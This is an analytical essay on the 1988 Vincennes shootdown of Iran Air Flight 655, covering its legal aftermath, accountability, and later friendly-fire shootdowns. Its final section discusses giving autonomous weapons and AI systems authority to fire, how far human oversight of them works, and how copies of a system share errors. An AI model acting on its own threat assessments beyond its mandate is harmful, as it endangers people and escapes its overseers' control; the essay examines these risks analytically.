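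When McCarthy (1991) wrote the law thesis *U.S.S. Vincennes (CG 49) Shootdown of Iran Air Flight #655*, Iran's lawsuit was pending and no international court had ruled on an aerial shootdown. McCarthy noted that the only earlier attempt to bring one before the International Court of Justice had failed for lack of jurisdiction. He predicted that the Court would hear Iran's case and accept the American claim of self-defense.

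A later judgment makes the second prediction look doubtful. In 2003 the Court found that American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 did not qualify as self-defense. It described the requirement of necessity as strict and objective, leaving no discretion to the state using force. The platforms were deliberate targets, so the case did not involve mistaken identity, but an objective standard leaves much less room for honest error than the standard Fogarty applied.

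### From the aviation inquiry to the settlement

Iran complained to the Security Council and ICAO within days. John Buche worked on the case at the State Department. In interviews published by ADST, an oral history archive for diplomats, he recalled that the United States planned to admit the mistake, express regret, offer compensation and avoid a formal condemnation. His office was anxious to prevent comparisons with the Soviet Union's destruction of a Korean airliner in 1983. Iran and the Soviets were quoting America's own rhetoric from that case.

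The plan worked, and on 20 July 1988 the Security Council expressed deep distress without assigning blame. ICAO's inquiry ended in November and, according to McCarthy, found that the crew's assessment of the aircraft was wrong but reasonable in the circumstances. This finding agrees with Fogarty's but is less independent than it looks, because American naval officers supplied the navigation data for the inquiry. In March 1989 the ICAO council adopted a resolution that attributed the destruction to errors. Buche described the resolution as a compromise.

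Iran wanted a finding that the United States had acted unlawfully, and it sued at the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989. The Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so Iran relied on treaties that both had signed. The pleadings in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000) set out the dispute over each:

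| Treaty | American objection | Iran's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944) | It allows appeals from ICAO's formal decisions on disputes, and the March 1989 resolution was not one | Allowing an appeal would strengthen ICAO |
| Montreal Convention on crimes against aviation (1971) | It covers individuals such as saboteurs, and was never meant for military forces in active hostilities | It applies to "any person", including agents of a state |
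| Treaty of Amity between Iran and the United States (1955) | It had nothing to do with the case, and Iran added it late | It was still in force and covered the unlawful use of force and interference with commerce |

Washington also objected that Iran had not tried to negotiate first. Iran replied that the United States had refused to negotiate and that the two positions were irreconcilable anyway.

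The argument about hostilities was awkward for both governments. The United States had sent its ships to the Gulf under peacetime rules but told the Court that they had been in combat. Iran denied that the two countries were in an armed conflict, although their forces had been exchanging fire when the airliner took off. If there was an armed conflict, the laws of war also applied, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

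The Court never ruled on any of this. In August 1994 the two governments told the Court they were negotiating and asked it to postpone the hearings indefinitely, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). They signed a settlement on 9 February 1996, and the Court removed the case from its list on 22 February.

Of the $131.8 million the United States paid, the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* assigns $61.8 million to the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. People often quote the full sum as compensation for the airliner, but the other $70 million was part of a wider settlement that also closed several older claims, mostly about frozen Iranian bank assets and oil revenue. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) records that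 $15 million of the $70 million went into an account that secured awards against Iran, and $55 million went to Iran's central bank.

It is unclear how much of the $70 million was for the airliner. The main text of the agreement gives no separate figure for the destroyed aircraft. The three Iranian members of the Tribunal attached a note saying that most of the total payment was evidently for the case at the International Court. The families' $61.8 million is slightly less than half of the total, so the three members must have thought that some of the rest was for that case too.

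In the agreement, the United States recognized the shootdown as "a terrible human tragedy" and expressed deep regret for the loss of life, but did not admit breaking the law. Iran gave up all further claims over the incident, and both sides agreed that the settlement would set no legal precedent.

The US government had taken much the same position from the start. President Reagan had offered *ex gratia* payments, meaning voluntary payments made without any legal duty, to the families of victims of every nationality. According to McCarthy, every government except Iran's accepted. Iran insisted that the United States admit that the attack was wrongful and that the money was owed, but in 1996 it accepted the money without that admission.

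### The censure and the medals

Only one crew member is publicly known to have come close to a formal reprimand. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air warfare adviser, whom the Los Angeles Times identified as Lieutenant Commander Lustig, for failing to make sure that what he told Rogers was accurate. The letter was non-punitive, about the mildest measure available. In the released text of Crist's endorsement, the government blacked out another action listed just before the letter.

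Crowe advised Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci to cancel the letter because he did not think the adviser's performance was culpable. He also argued that such a letter is meant to be a private lesson that stays out of an officer's record, and that the publicity had made this impossible. Carlucci ordered the letter withdrawn on 19 August.

The point about publicity is fair to the officer, but it means that the more attention a failure attracts, the harder it becomes to use the mild correction designed for failures short of misconduct. Unless a superior is willing to impose something harsher, the officer receives no correction. Yet the letter was meant to teach the lesson in Crowe's own recommendation about confirming important reports.

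Rogers stayed in command of Vincennes and received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. He retired in August 1991. The crews of Vincennes and Montgomery received combat action ribbons. When a congressman asked Crowe in 1992 whether he found any fault with Rogers's actions, Crowe said he found no "malperformance of a criminal nature", which left open whether he found any lesser fault. Evans replied that military law can hold a commander accountable for conduct that is not criminal.

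Carlson suspected that the investigators had avoided this middle ground because they would have had no place to stop. Blaming him for failing to speak up, he told Evans, would have led them to Rogers, and then to Less, who had given Rogers permission. Carlson was involved himself and was guessing at their motives, but the investigators did work for the command that would have been questioned next.

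### The blame placed on Iran

Fogarty held that Iran shared responsibility because it let an airliner fly low near hostilities that had gone on for hours. Crowe called Iran's actions the "proximate cause" of the accident, meaning the cause the law treats as decisive. He described the pilots' failure to monitor the civil distress frequency and answer calls on it as "significantly negligent".

Iran had some responsibility. Its boats were harassing merchant ships, and it ran airline flights from a military airfield near those operations. A government that does this should have a way to warn its air traffic controllers about fighting offshore. The pilots of Flight 655 may also not have monitored the civil frequency.

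The case for treating Iran as the principal cause is much weaker. Crowe's argument starts from the claim that the Iranians began the surface battle, which the timeline makes doubtful. He also wrote in the same endorsement that the airliner probably had not been told about the fighting. Vincennes opened fire only four minutes before the aircraft took off, so a warning would have had to get from the boats to the control tower almost immediately.

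American reviewers also judged the two sides by different standards. They excused the Vincennes's crew for failing to get correct information across one room in seven minutes, because the men were busy and under stress, but blamed Iran for failing to get information from gunboats to an airport in four minutes. They made allowances for Rogers's workload but not for that of the airliner's pilots, who were busy with the climb.

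### A wrong with no one answerable

The reviewers judged Less by what Vincennes told him, Rogers by what his adviser told him, and the coordinator who had reported the descent by the stress he was under. Each judgment is defensible, but the reviewers ended up attributing the error to the person with the least power over the situation and then excusing him. Reviewers using the same method would clear nearly everyone in any organization where people act on one another's reports.

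People made choices that shaped this accident well before the last seven minutes, and they had months to consider what might go wrong. They let captains fire on inferred intent, labeled every flight from Iran an assumed enemy, and gave no one the job of confirming a report that could trigger a shot. These choices count against the view that the shootdown was a terrible accident for which nobody has to answer. Reagan's spokesman came close to that view when he called the shootdown "ultimately the result" of the war between Iran and Iraq.

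If an agent's defense is that he stayed within his mandate, the next question is whether the principal who wrote it is responsible. The principal chose the terms, wanted the benefits of quick action and could foresee that some judgments would be wrong. It therefore has good reason to accept liability for those errors, even when no individual deserves punishment. This would not make captains hesitate to defend their ships, because the state would be liable.

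Acting within a mandate also does not mean acting well. The rules allowed Rogers to fire on his own judgment, but they did not require him to take his ship north, and no rule kept the adviser from looking at his console. Officers can deserve criticism for such choices without deserving a court-martial. Crowe worried that commanders need latitude to function in combat. That is a good argument against punishing honest mistakes, but it gives little reason to avoid identifying them.

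The United States paid as a principal might, but it called the payment voluntary. The sum may have mattered more to the families than the label, but the label let Washington leave open what it had done wrong, which it would have had to explain if it had admitted liability. In an oral history interview begun in 1997, Carlucci defended Rogers by saying that the aircraft "was not squawking a civilian indicator at the time", although the investigation report, whose findings he had approved, says that it was squawking one for the entire flight.

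## What changed afterwards, and later shootdowns under similar authority

Carlucci sent Fogarty's approved report to the Secretary of the Navy for action. Its recommendations did not change the grounds on which captains could fire. Most were meant to give a captain better information about an aircraft by the time he had to decide.

### What the review ordered

The table gives the main recommendations in the U.S. Department of Defense report and how Fogarty's superiors responded.

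| Recommendation | Problem behind it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the rules of engagement unchanged | None. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied them correctly | Approved |
| Consider showing altitude on the large screens | Officers had to read a console or trust a colleague | Approved. Crowe suggested adding "ascending" or "descending" |
| Look for a way to make the IFF range gate follow a selected aircraft | The supervisor matched another aircraft's reply to the airliner | Approved |
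| Find out why the internal voice circuit degraded | Too many stations had plugged into it | Approved |
| Train crews among simulated airliners | They had little practice at recognizing one | Approved |
| Brief arriving ships more fully on airline traffic, and keep working with controllers | Ships had too little current flight information | Approved |
| Ask ICAO to redraw the Gulf's air routes, and meanwhile have flights climb to 25,000 feet before crossing | Airliners flew low near the fighting | Approved |
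| Strengthen the anti-air warfare coordinator's post, and relieve the adviser of radio reporting | The adviser was too busy to assess the aircraft independently | Approved |
| Study how stress affects crews in modern warships | Witnesses contradicted the ship's data | Approved. Crist also wanted stress built into battle simulations |
| Change the radio warnings | Pilots could not tell which aircraft a ship was calling | Crist rejected it because Less had already issued a revised warning |

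Fogarty asked the Navy to "reassess the design" of the large screens and "investigate the best means" of linking the IFF gate to a selected aircraft, so Carlucci's approval committed the Navy to studying these changes but not to making them. The IFF change was especially promising because it would remove a step that an operator could forget, whereas an altitude display would still depend on somebody looking at it.

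General Crist also ordered a correction to the "unknown assumed enemy" guidance. This may have been the most important change for airliners. The guidance was in the task force's internal directives, so he could change it without revising the rules of engagement.

Fogarty doubted that individual ships could keep accurate information on all the airline traffic in the Gulf. The Navy later fitted warships in the area with civil-band radios that crews could retune quickly, and sought access to flight plans. With such a radio, someone aboard Vincennes could have listened to the airliner's pilot talking to Bandar Abbas.

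None of the published recommendations required a second check before firing, and the rules did not change, so a later captain could still fire on the basis of one unconfirmed report. Crowe only asked Rogers and his administrative superiors to consider his advice about confirming important reports. He also wanted crews operating near airliners to follow a formal process for designating targets.

### Research on decisions under stress

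The shootdown also led the Navy to start a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which the Office of Naval Research funded for about nine years. Its researchers studied how pressure and ambiguous information affect the people in a combat information center, and whether training or better displays could help them.

Much of the work took place in a laboratory where six computer workstations imitated the consoles of an Aegis cruiser. Naval officers worked through simulated crises close to shore, with many contacts to sort and little time. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that existing systems served even experienced officers poorly in these tests. The officers sometimes lost track of the situation, and time pressure made confirmation bias and task fixation worse.

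The researchers then built a prototype display with six parts. One showed a contact's past movement as well as its present position, so users could see a climb without remembering an earlier altitude. Another set out the evidence for and against an assessment of the contact. The design followed the view of expert decision-making associated with Gary Klein.

With the prototype, officers needed less discussion to clarify what was happening, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive action against imminent threats. These gains are useful, but they mostly concern real attackers. The crew of Vincennes thought they were defending against an imminent threat when they shot down an airliner. To show that a display would prevent a similar mistake, researchers would also have to count how often teams fired on harmless aircraft with and without it.

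Other experiments tested training. In *Adaptive Team Coordination*, Entin and Serfaty (1999) taught teams to adapt to heavy workload by supplying information before a colleague asked for it. The trained teams improved and did better than a control group. This method saves time when everyone understands the situation correctly, but it could make a shared mistake worse, because people who anticipate each other's needs ask fewer questions.

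One of the program's training experiments found a clear effect from training but no conclusive effect from the level of stress. This may reflect the limits of the laboratory, since nobody in a simulation fears being killed. Even so, the program produced better evidence for its remedies than for the theory that stress had caused the error on Vincennes. In its last two years, the program turned to testing training and displays together.

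### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects, and the system can fire automatically or only when its crew gives the command.

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery guarding an air base in Kuwait shot down the second of two British Tornado jets returning to the base, killing both men aboard. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, summarizes the two inquiries that followed. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defense. Britain's Ministry of Defence said they had about a minute to decide.

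The American investigators thought the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. The British inquiry also criticized the rules of engagement, the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, and unrealistic training. Nobody expected such missiles in that area, so a short delay would have carried little risk and might have let the battery's crew or the system recognize the aircraft. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have shown its crew more of the surrounding air traffic.

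Eleven days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer directing the engagement told the crews to make their launchers ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, whereas Rogers had to turn a key after deciding to fire.

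The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. Allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged. Yet the system's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Vincennes crew had a similar problem, having trained in exercises with far more attackers than there were in the waters around their ship. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by Shukla complained that in training "you're taught to react so quickly".

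### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defense unit shot down a Boeing 737 shortly after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Its air defenses expected a counterattack, but the government had left the airspace open. The aircraft took off almost an hour late; Flight 655 had also left late.

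Iran denied responsibility for three days. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, then said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. By his account, the operator could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

According to the final report by Iran's civil aviation authority, published in March 2021, the unit had moved during the night and its crew had failed to realign the launcher to north. The error was more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport seemed to be approaching the capital from another direction. The operator tried to report the aircraft to a coordination center, but the message did not get through. He fired one missile about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft and a second about 30 seconds later.

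Unlike Rogers, the operator had no authority to decide alone. The procedure described in the report did not allow him to fire if he could not reach the center, but he fired anyway, and nothing in the launcher prevented it.

The state whose forces had fired produced the report, and outsiders could check little of it. A Canadian government team that reviewed the evidence in 2021 found no sign that anyone had planned the shootdown. But it rejected one operator's error as a sufficient explanation and blamed senior officials for recklessness, including their failure to close the airspace. Critics had objected to the narrow focus of Fogarty's inquiry for similar reasons.

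### USS Gettysburg in 2024

The closest parallel to Vincennes involved USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class. In December 2024 Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, defending ships against drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December (22 December local time), Gettysburg's crew fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets that were coming in to land on the carrier. The first destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed within one or two aircraft lengths of another jet.

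The carrier's strike group operated under command by negation, which Rogers had used inside his own ship. The captain of Gettysburg could fire on his own judgment unless the strike group's commanders overruled him. He was also in charge of air and missile defense for the whole group, as Rogers had been for Less's task force, so in both cases the officer who would normally have questioned a doubtful air defense decision was the one making it.

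He had little time to decide. In Shukla's timeline, the crew detected two tracks at 23:23, announced at 23:24 that they were engaging the first, and fired at the second about 40 seconds after the first launch. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts both launches slightly later, between 23:25 and 23:26, which would allow at most about three minutes.

The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg thought the two jets were anti-ship cruise missiles when they shot down the leading one. The strike group had attacked Houthi positions for the first time that evening, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected. People aboard Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and had labeled the two jets "unknown". The leading jet was flying at 300 knots, passing 2,000 feet, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, who were expecting it.

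The ship's equipment should have shown this but was unreliable. Shukla reports that its IFF system had malfunctioned an average of eleven times a day in the week before. It had failed and needed resetting five times in the last five hours, and nobody reported those failures to the strike group. Link 16, the data network ships and jets use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.

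Investigators wrote that the Gettysburg crew had acted on "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working. This resembles scenario fulfillment, but the crew were mistaken about their equipment as well as the aircraft. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they relied too heavily on the ship's technology. On Vincennes, the adviser trusted his colleagues over a console that was correct. Telling crews to trust their displays would therefore have helped in 1988 but might have done harm in 2024.

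A crew also needs to know how strongly a missing reply suggests a missile. If a working IFF system gets replies from 99 of every 100 friendly jets, silence is 100 times likelier from a missile than from a friendly jet. If faults hide half of the friendly replies, silence is only twice as likely from a missile. A missing reply looked the same to the crew whether or not the system was working, and those on watch did not know that it had failed.

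Shared training might have made up for some of this, but Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Nobody from the carrier's air wing could remember anyone from the cruiser's air defense staff attending the briefing for the attack. The cruiser's crew had a few printed slides from the briefing, but they did not include the plan for the defending fighters. The crew also had too little practice at telling attackers from friendly aircraft.

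Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that officers across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, yet the group's battle watch captain gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Investigators thought the admiral in command should have prevented the second shot. That would have been difficult if he had only the 40 seconds between launches, though his staff could have raised doubts before the first.

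The Navy was much harder on this captain than it had been on Rogers. Investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy removed him from command in January 2025. They judged him against the "totality of information available" to him, including his opportunity to understand and fix the faults in his ship and crew, whereas Fogarty had cleared Rogers on "the information presented" to him. By the 2024 standard, Rogers would have had to account for the correct altitude shown on his ship's consoles and for how he had rearranged the watch.

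It is unclear whether the Navy had deliberately adopted a stricter standard. The captain of Gettysburg may have had weaker grounds for firing, and he had shot at American aircraft. In 1988 the government was also facing claims from Iran, which gave it a reason to avoid calling the Vincennes shootdown unreasonable.

If one counts only the lives immediately at stake, the threshold for firing on a two-seat jet is only about 5 percent, as with an F-14 on patrol. But a strike group whose ships followed that rule every night would soon shoot down more of its own jets, and its pilots would stop trusting the ships. The low threshold also assumes that there is no time to check, but investigators thought there was.

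Responsibility went further up the chain of command than it had in 1988. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the strike group's faulty equipment and inexperience. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes poor cohesion across the group, too little joint training, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not challenge the decision strongly enough.

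Officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. They said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis and had begun 15 training initiatives.

### Two shootdowns in the 2026 Iran war

On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses and reports that all six crew members survived. Two days later, the *Wall Street Journal* cited people familiar with the first reports who said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting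 Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* reports that a single F/A-18 had apparently fired three missiles.

An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, after Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports a preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. The pilot survived.

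Both cases fit the familiar setting of a real attack with friendly aircraft nearby. But no published inquiry into either one explains who authorized the shots, what they believed or how long they had to decide, so neither can be used to test the lessons of 1988.

### Which causes recur

| Case | Who could fire | Time to decide | What they believed | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain, on his own judgment | Under 4 minutes | An F-14 was attacking | A prudent decision based on false reports |
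| Tornado, 2003 | The Patriot crew, in self-defense | About 1 minute | A missile was homing in on their radar | Probable IFF failure, poor classification criteria and training |
| Flight 752, 2020 | The operator, but only with permission | About 45 seconds | A cruise missile was approaching | Misaligned launcher, fired without permission |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain, unless overruled | 1 to 3 minutes | Cruise missiles were approaching | Neither reasonable nor prudent |

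In every case, the people who fired had good reason to expect an attack, but not from the aircraft they fired at. Someone else had information that could have corrected them. An officer on Vincennes had suggested that the aircraft was an airliner, and the carrier's controllers were handling the jets that Gettysburg fired at. The Patriot crew lacked the equipment to learn what others knew about the Tornado, and the Iranian operator could not reach his coordination center.

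Consulting a superior was not a reliable check either. Less agreed to the shot without being able to see the aircraft. The staff aboard the Truman could have overruled Gettysburg but stayed silent. The operator who shot down Flight 752 needed permission and fired without it. Requiring approval helps only if the superior has separate information and the operator will wait for an answer.

Other causes were specific to 1988. None of the later inquiries described a crew reporting a descent while its own instruments showed a climb. Only the Vincennes case involved the stray military reply, the label applied to every flight from Iran, and the radio warnings that an airliner could not receive. It was also the only case with a gun battle, although the Gettysburg crew had their own distractions.

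The Navy aimed its technical recommendations mainly at the particular failures aboard the Vincennes. A large altitude display would have done little for the Gettysburg crew, because a jet descending to land on a carrier can look like a missile descending toward it. Training in how to handle doubtful identifications and a duty to challenge mistaken decisions would have been more useful in both cases. Fogarty and Crowe had recommended versions of each, but investigators found both lacking 36 years later.

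### Decisions that leave no record

All these cases became public because someone shot down the wrong aircraft, so they are a poor guide to how often pre-delegated authority goes wrong. The error rate also depends heavily on what one counts. In 2003, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles and two allied aircraft, so 18 percent of their engagements were mistakes. Allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot units shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but many of those sorties never came near a Patriot battery.

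More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, and the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times by the night Gettysburg fired on the jets. Crews must have made many correct decisions under the same kind of authority, some of which saved their ships. Some crews may have been right by luck, but few outsiders will ever learn how sound the reasoning was, because a successful interception rarely leads to a public inquiry.

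Decisions to hold fire are even harder to find. If a captain waits and the contact turns out to be an airliner, it flies on and nobody aboard knows that a warship was tracking it. The Gettysburg crew also targeted a third American jet that night but did not fire, and the public knows about it only because investigators were already examining the other two.

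## Giving AI systems authority to act on their own threat assessments

Rogers had to turn a key before his ship could fire, but armed forces have long had weapons that can select and engage targets without a human decision on every shot, under conditions that people define beforehand. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Aegis itself, Patriot batteries and Phalanx, a warship's close-in gun. An Aegis crew can choose a mode called Auto-Special, in which the computer launches missiles at whatever meets preset criteria unless somebody intervenes. Writers who discuss how far to extend such authority often cite the Vincennes, but they draw opposite lessons from it.

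### A human to decide, or a computer to believe

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, wants to keep a human in charge. In *Army of None* he describes the person supervising a system like Aegis as a "circuit breaker" who can step outside the system's rules and stop it. He asked Captain Galluch, a naval officer with decades of Aegis experience, about letting an Aegis ship fight with nobody aboard. Galluch had apparently never considered the idea. He thought the Navy would have to "build a little, test a little", and he expected "a Vincennes-like response" at first. Aegis had improved since 1988 because the Navy had learned from its mistakes, and a fully autonomous weapon would start without that history.

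The Vincennes case is hard to use as an argument for a human veto, because Rogers already had one. He chose to hold fire at 20 miles, then fired on an airliner that the ship's computers were tracking correctly. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defense systems, lists Flight 655 first among its four cases on the operator's role, and its title suggests doubt about how much an operator's presence achieves.

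Scharre has a better argument, which holds even if humans are no more accurate than machines. Rogers's crew fired two missiles at one aircraft and stopped. A faulty automatic system could keep firing at the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and every other system of the same type would have the same fault. He therefore calls the question of whether machines make fewer mistakes than people a "red herring", and asks instead how much damage a failure could do.

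That goes too far, because the expected harm depends on both how often a system fails and how much damage each failure does. Suppose crews wrongly shoot down one aircraft in every 1,000 tense encounters, while an automatic system fails in one of every 10,000 but destroys five aircraft each time. The automatic system would destroy half as many aircraft. Scharre's argument is strongest when nobody can put an upper limit on the damage from one failure.

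Others think the crew should have trusted the computer more. Their best evidence comes from Fogarty, who wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on his command system's data. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, suggests that Aegis in automatic mode might have classified Flight 655 as friendly. The article still recommends a human check in every mode.

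The article also states that systems on other ships had automatically classified the airliner as friendly, which conflicts with Fogarty's findings. Human operators on the frigate Sides recognized a civil code, and they had received the F-14 label from Vincennes. As Admiral Crowe pointed out, Aegis could measure an aircraft's altitude and speed but not identify its type. The correct altitude was evidence against an attack, but it could not show that the aircraft was an airliner.

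An automatic mode would have acted on whatever criteria officers had loaded into it. If they had told it to fire on any unidentified aircraft from Iran that came within 20 miles without answering a warning, which is close to what the crew of Vincennes told the admiral they would do, the computer would have launched more than a minute and a half before Rogers did. If the criteria had required a recorded descent or a military reply in the ship's track files, it would not have fired, because the computers recorded neither. Automation would have prevented the misreported altitude, but the computer would still have followed any mistaken criteria it was given.

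*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, looks instead at why the correct data were so hard to use. It discusses RCA, the company that built Aegis, which Fogarty's report never mentions. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He argued for this until he was "literally screaming" at his boss, but crews did not get the indicator. By Jaffe's account, RCA wrote a specification and sent it to the Navy, whose officers then met with the company once, for a few hours. Crews later tested Aegis in trials where they could deduce the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks.

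Given this history, some responsibility belongs to people whom the 1988 reviews left out. The history explains why checking the altitude was harder than it should have been, but not why the air warfare adviser never looked at the altitude figure in front of him.

Software could also flag contradictions between reports. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that enemy fighters were closing in, so he authorized his men to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He thinks such software might have helped, but he would leave the decision to a person.

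Ramos's proposal would have suited the Vincennes. A program could have warned that the track tagged as an F-14 was climbing and that the ship's files contained no military reply from the aircraft. But he concedes that weapons might safely act alone over open ocean or in structured airspace, where sensors can distinguish targets more easily. Flight 655 was over the sea, on an established airline route, and the radar tracked it almost perfectly. The difficulty was identifying the aircraft and its pilot's intent, so a clear radar picture is a poor reason for letting weapons act alone.

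### What American policy allows

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

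The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes several safeguards. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must break off or get further input from its operator. Its design must minimize the likelihood and consequences of failures. If machine learning or anything else changes how the system operates, the developers must test it again. Some autonomous weapons also need a second review by senior officials.

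The directive does not require the senior review for systems that defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The 2023 version extends this exemption to systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The exemption has the same justification as the hostile intent rule of 1988, since a missile may arrive before anyone can ask for permission. It also has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the approaching object is an attacker, which is what Rogers got wrong. If a computer classifies an airliner as a missile, the system will treat it as one until a supervisor notices, and the supervisor may have less time than Rogers had.

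The senior review may not have stopped many weapons. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review for "urgent military need". A later law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, each notice must explain the reason for the waiver and how long it will last.

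On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

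Senators want to put some of the directive's testing rules into law through the annual defense bill. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. Horowitz, who has left government, told NOTUS that the rewrite did not especially worry him because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. More reliable equipment would not have helped much in 1988, because the Aegis radar and computers worked well.

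AI companies have also tried to set limits. Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today describes the Pentagon's measures against the company in February and March as unprecedented and coercive. The dispute was partly about who may write the terms on which a machine acts. That question never arose with Rogers, because only his superiors wrote the terms on which he acted.

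### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

On the Vincennes, the US government was the principal, acting through Central Command and Rear Admiral Less, and Rogers was the agent. His mandate was the rules of engagement plus the default label, the intelligence warnings and his superiors' emphasis on not absorbing a first attack.

When an organization lets an AI system act on suspected threats, the organization is the principal and the system is the agent. The system's mandate includes its written instructions and technical permissions. Training also matters because it affects how the system interprets ambiguous instructions, much as exercises full of attackers may have affected the Vincennes crew. An organization that reviews only the instructions could miss the equivalent of the "unknown assumed enemy" label.

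Unlike Rogers, software has no life to defend. His orders referred to an "inherent right and responsibility" of self-defense, but a software agent has only the authority that someone gave it. Its own destruction should count for little beyond the cost of replacing it, though the risk to any people it is guarding still counts. If an uncrewed ship protects nobody else, the threshold for firing on an aircraft that might be an airliner rises close to certainty, because waiting puts no lives at risk. The Pentagon's exemption for systems that defend uncrewed vessels is therefore harder to justify on grounds of urgency than the one for crewed ships.

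Copies of a program can also share an error. Commander Carlson on Sides looked at the same aircraft as Rogers and judged it harmless. The Army researcher John Hawley told Scharre for *Army of None* that another person in the same situation might well assess it differently, whereas a machine will repeat its mistake, and so will every other machine of its type. If two independent reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of missing an error, both will miss it 1 percent of the time, but two identical copies looking at the same data may both miss it 10 percent of the time. In that case, the second copy's agreement would add no more evidence than Less's uninformed concurrence did.

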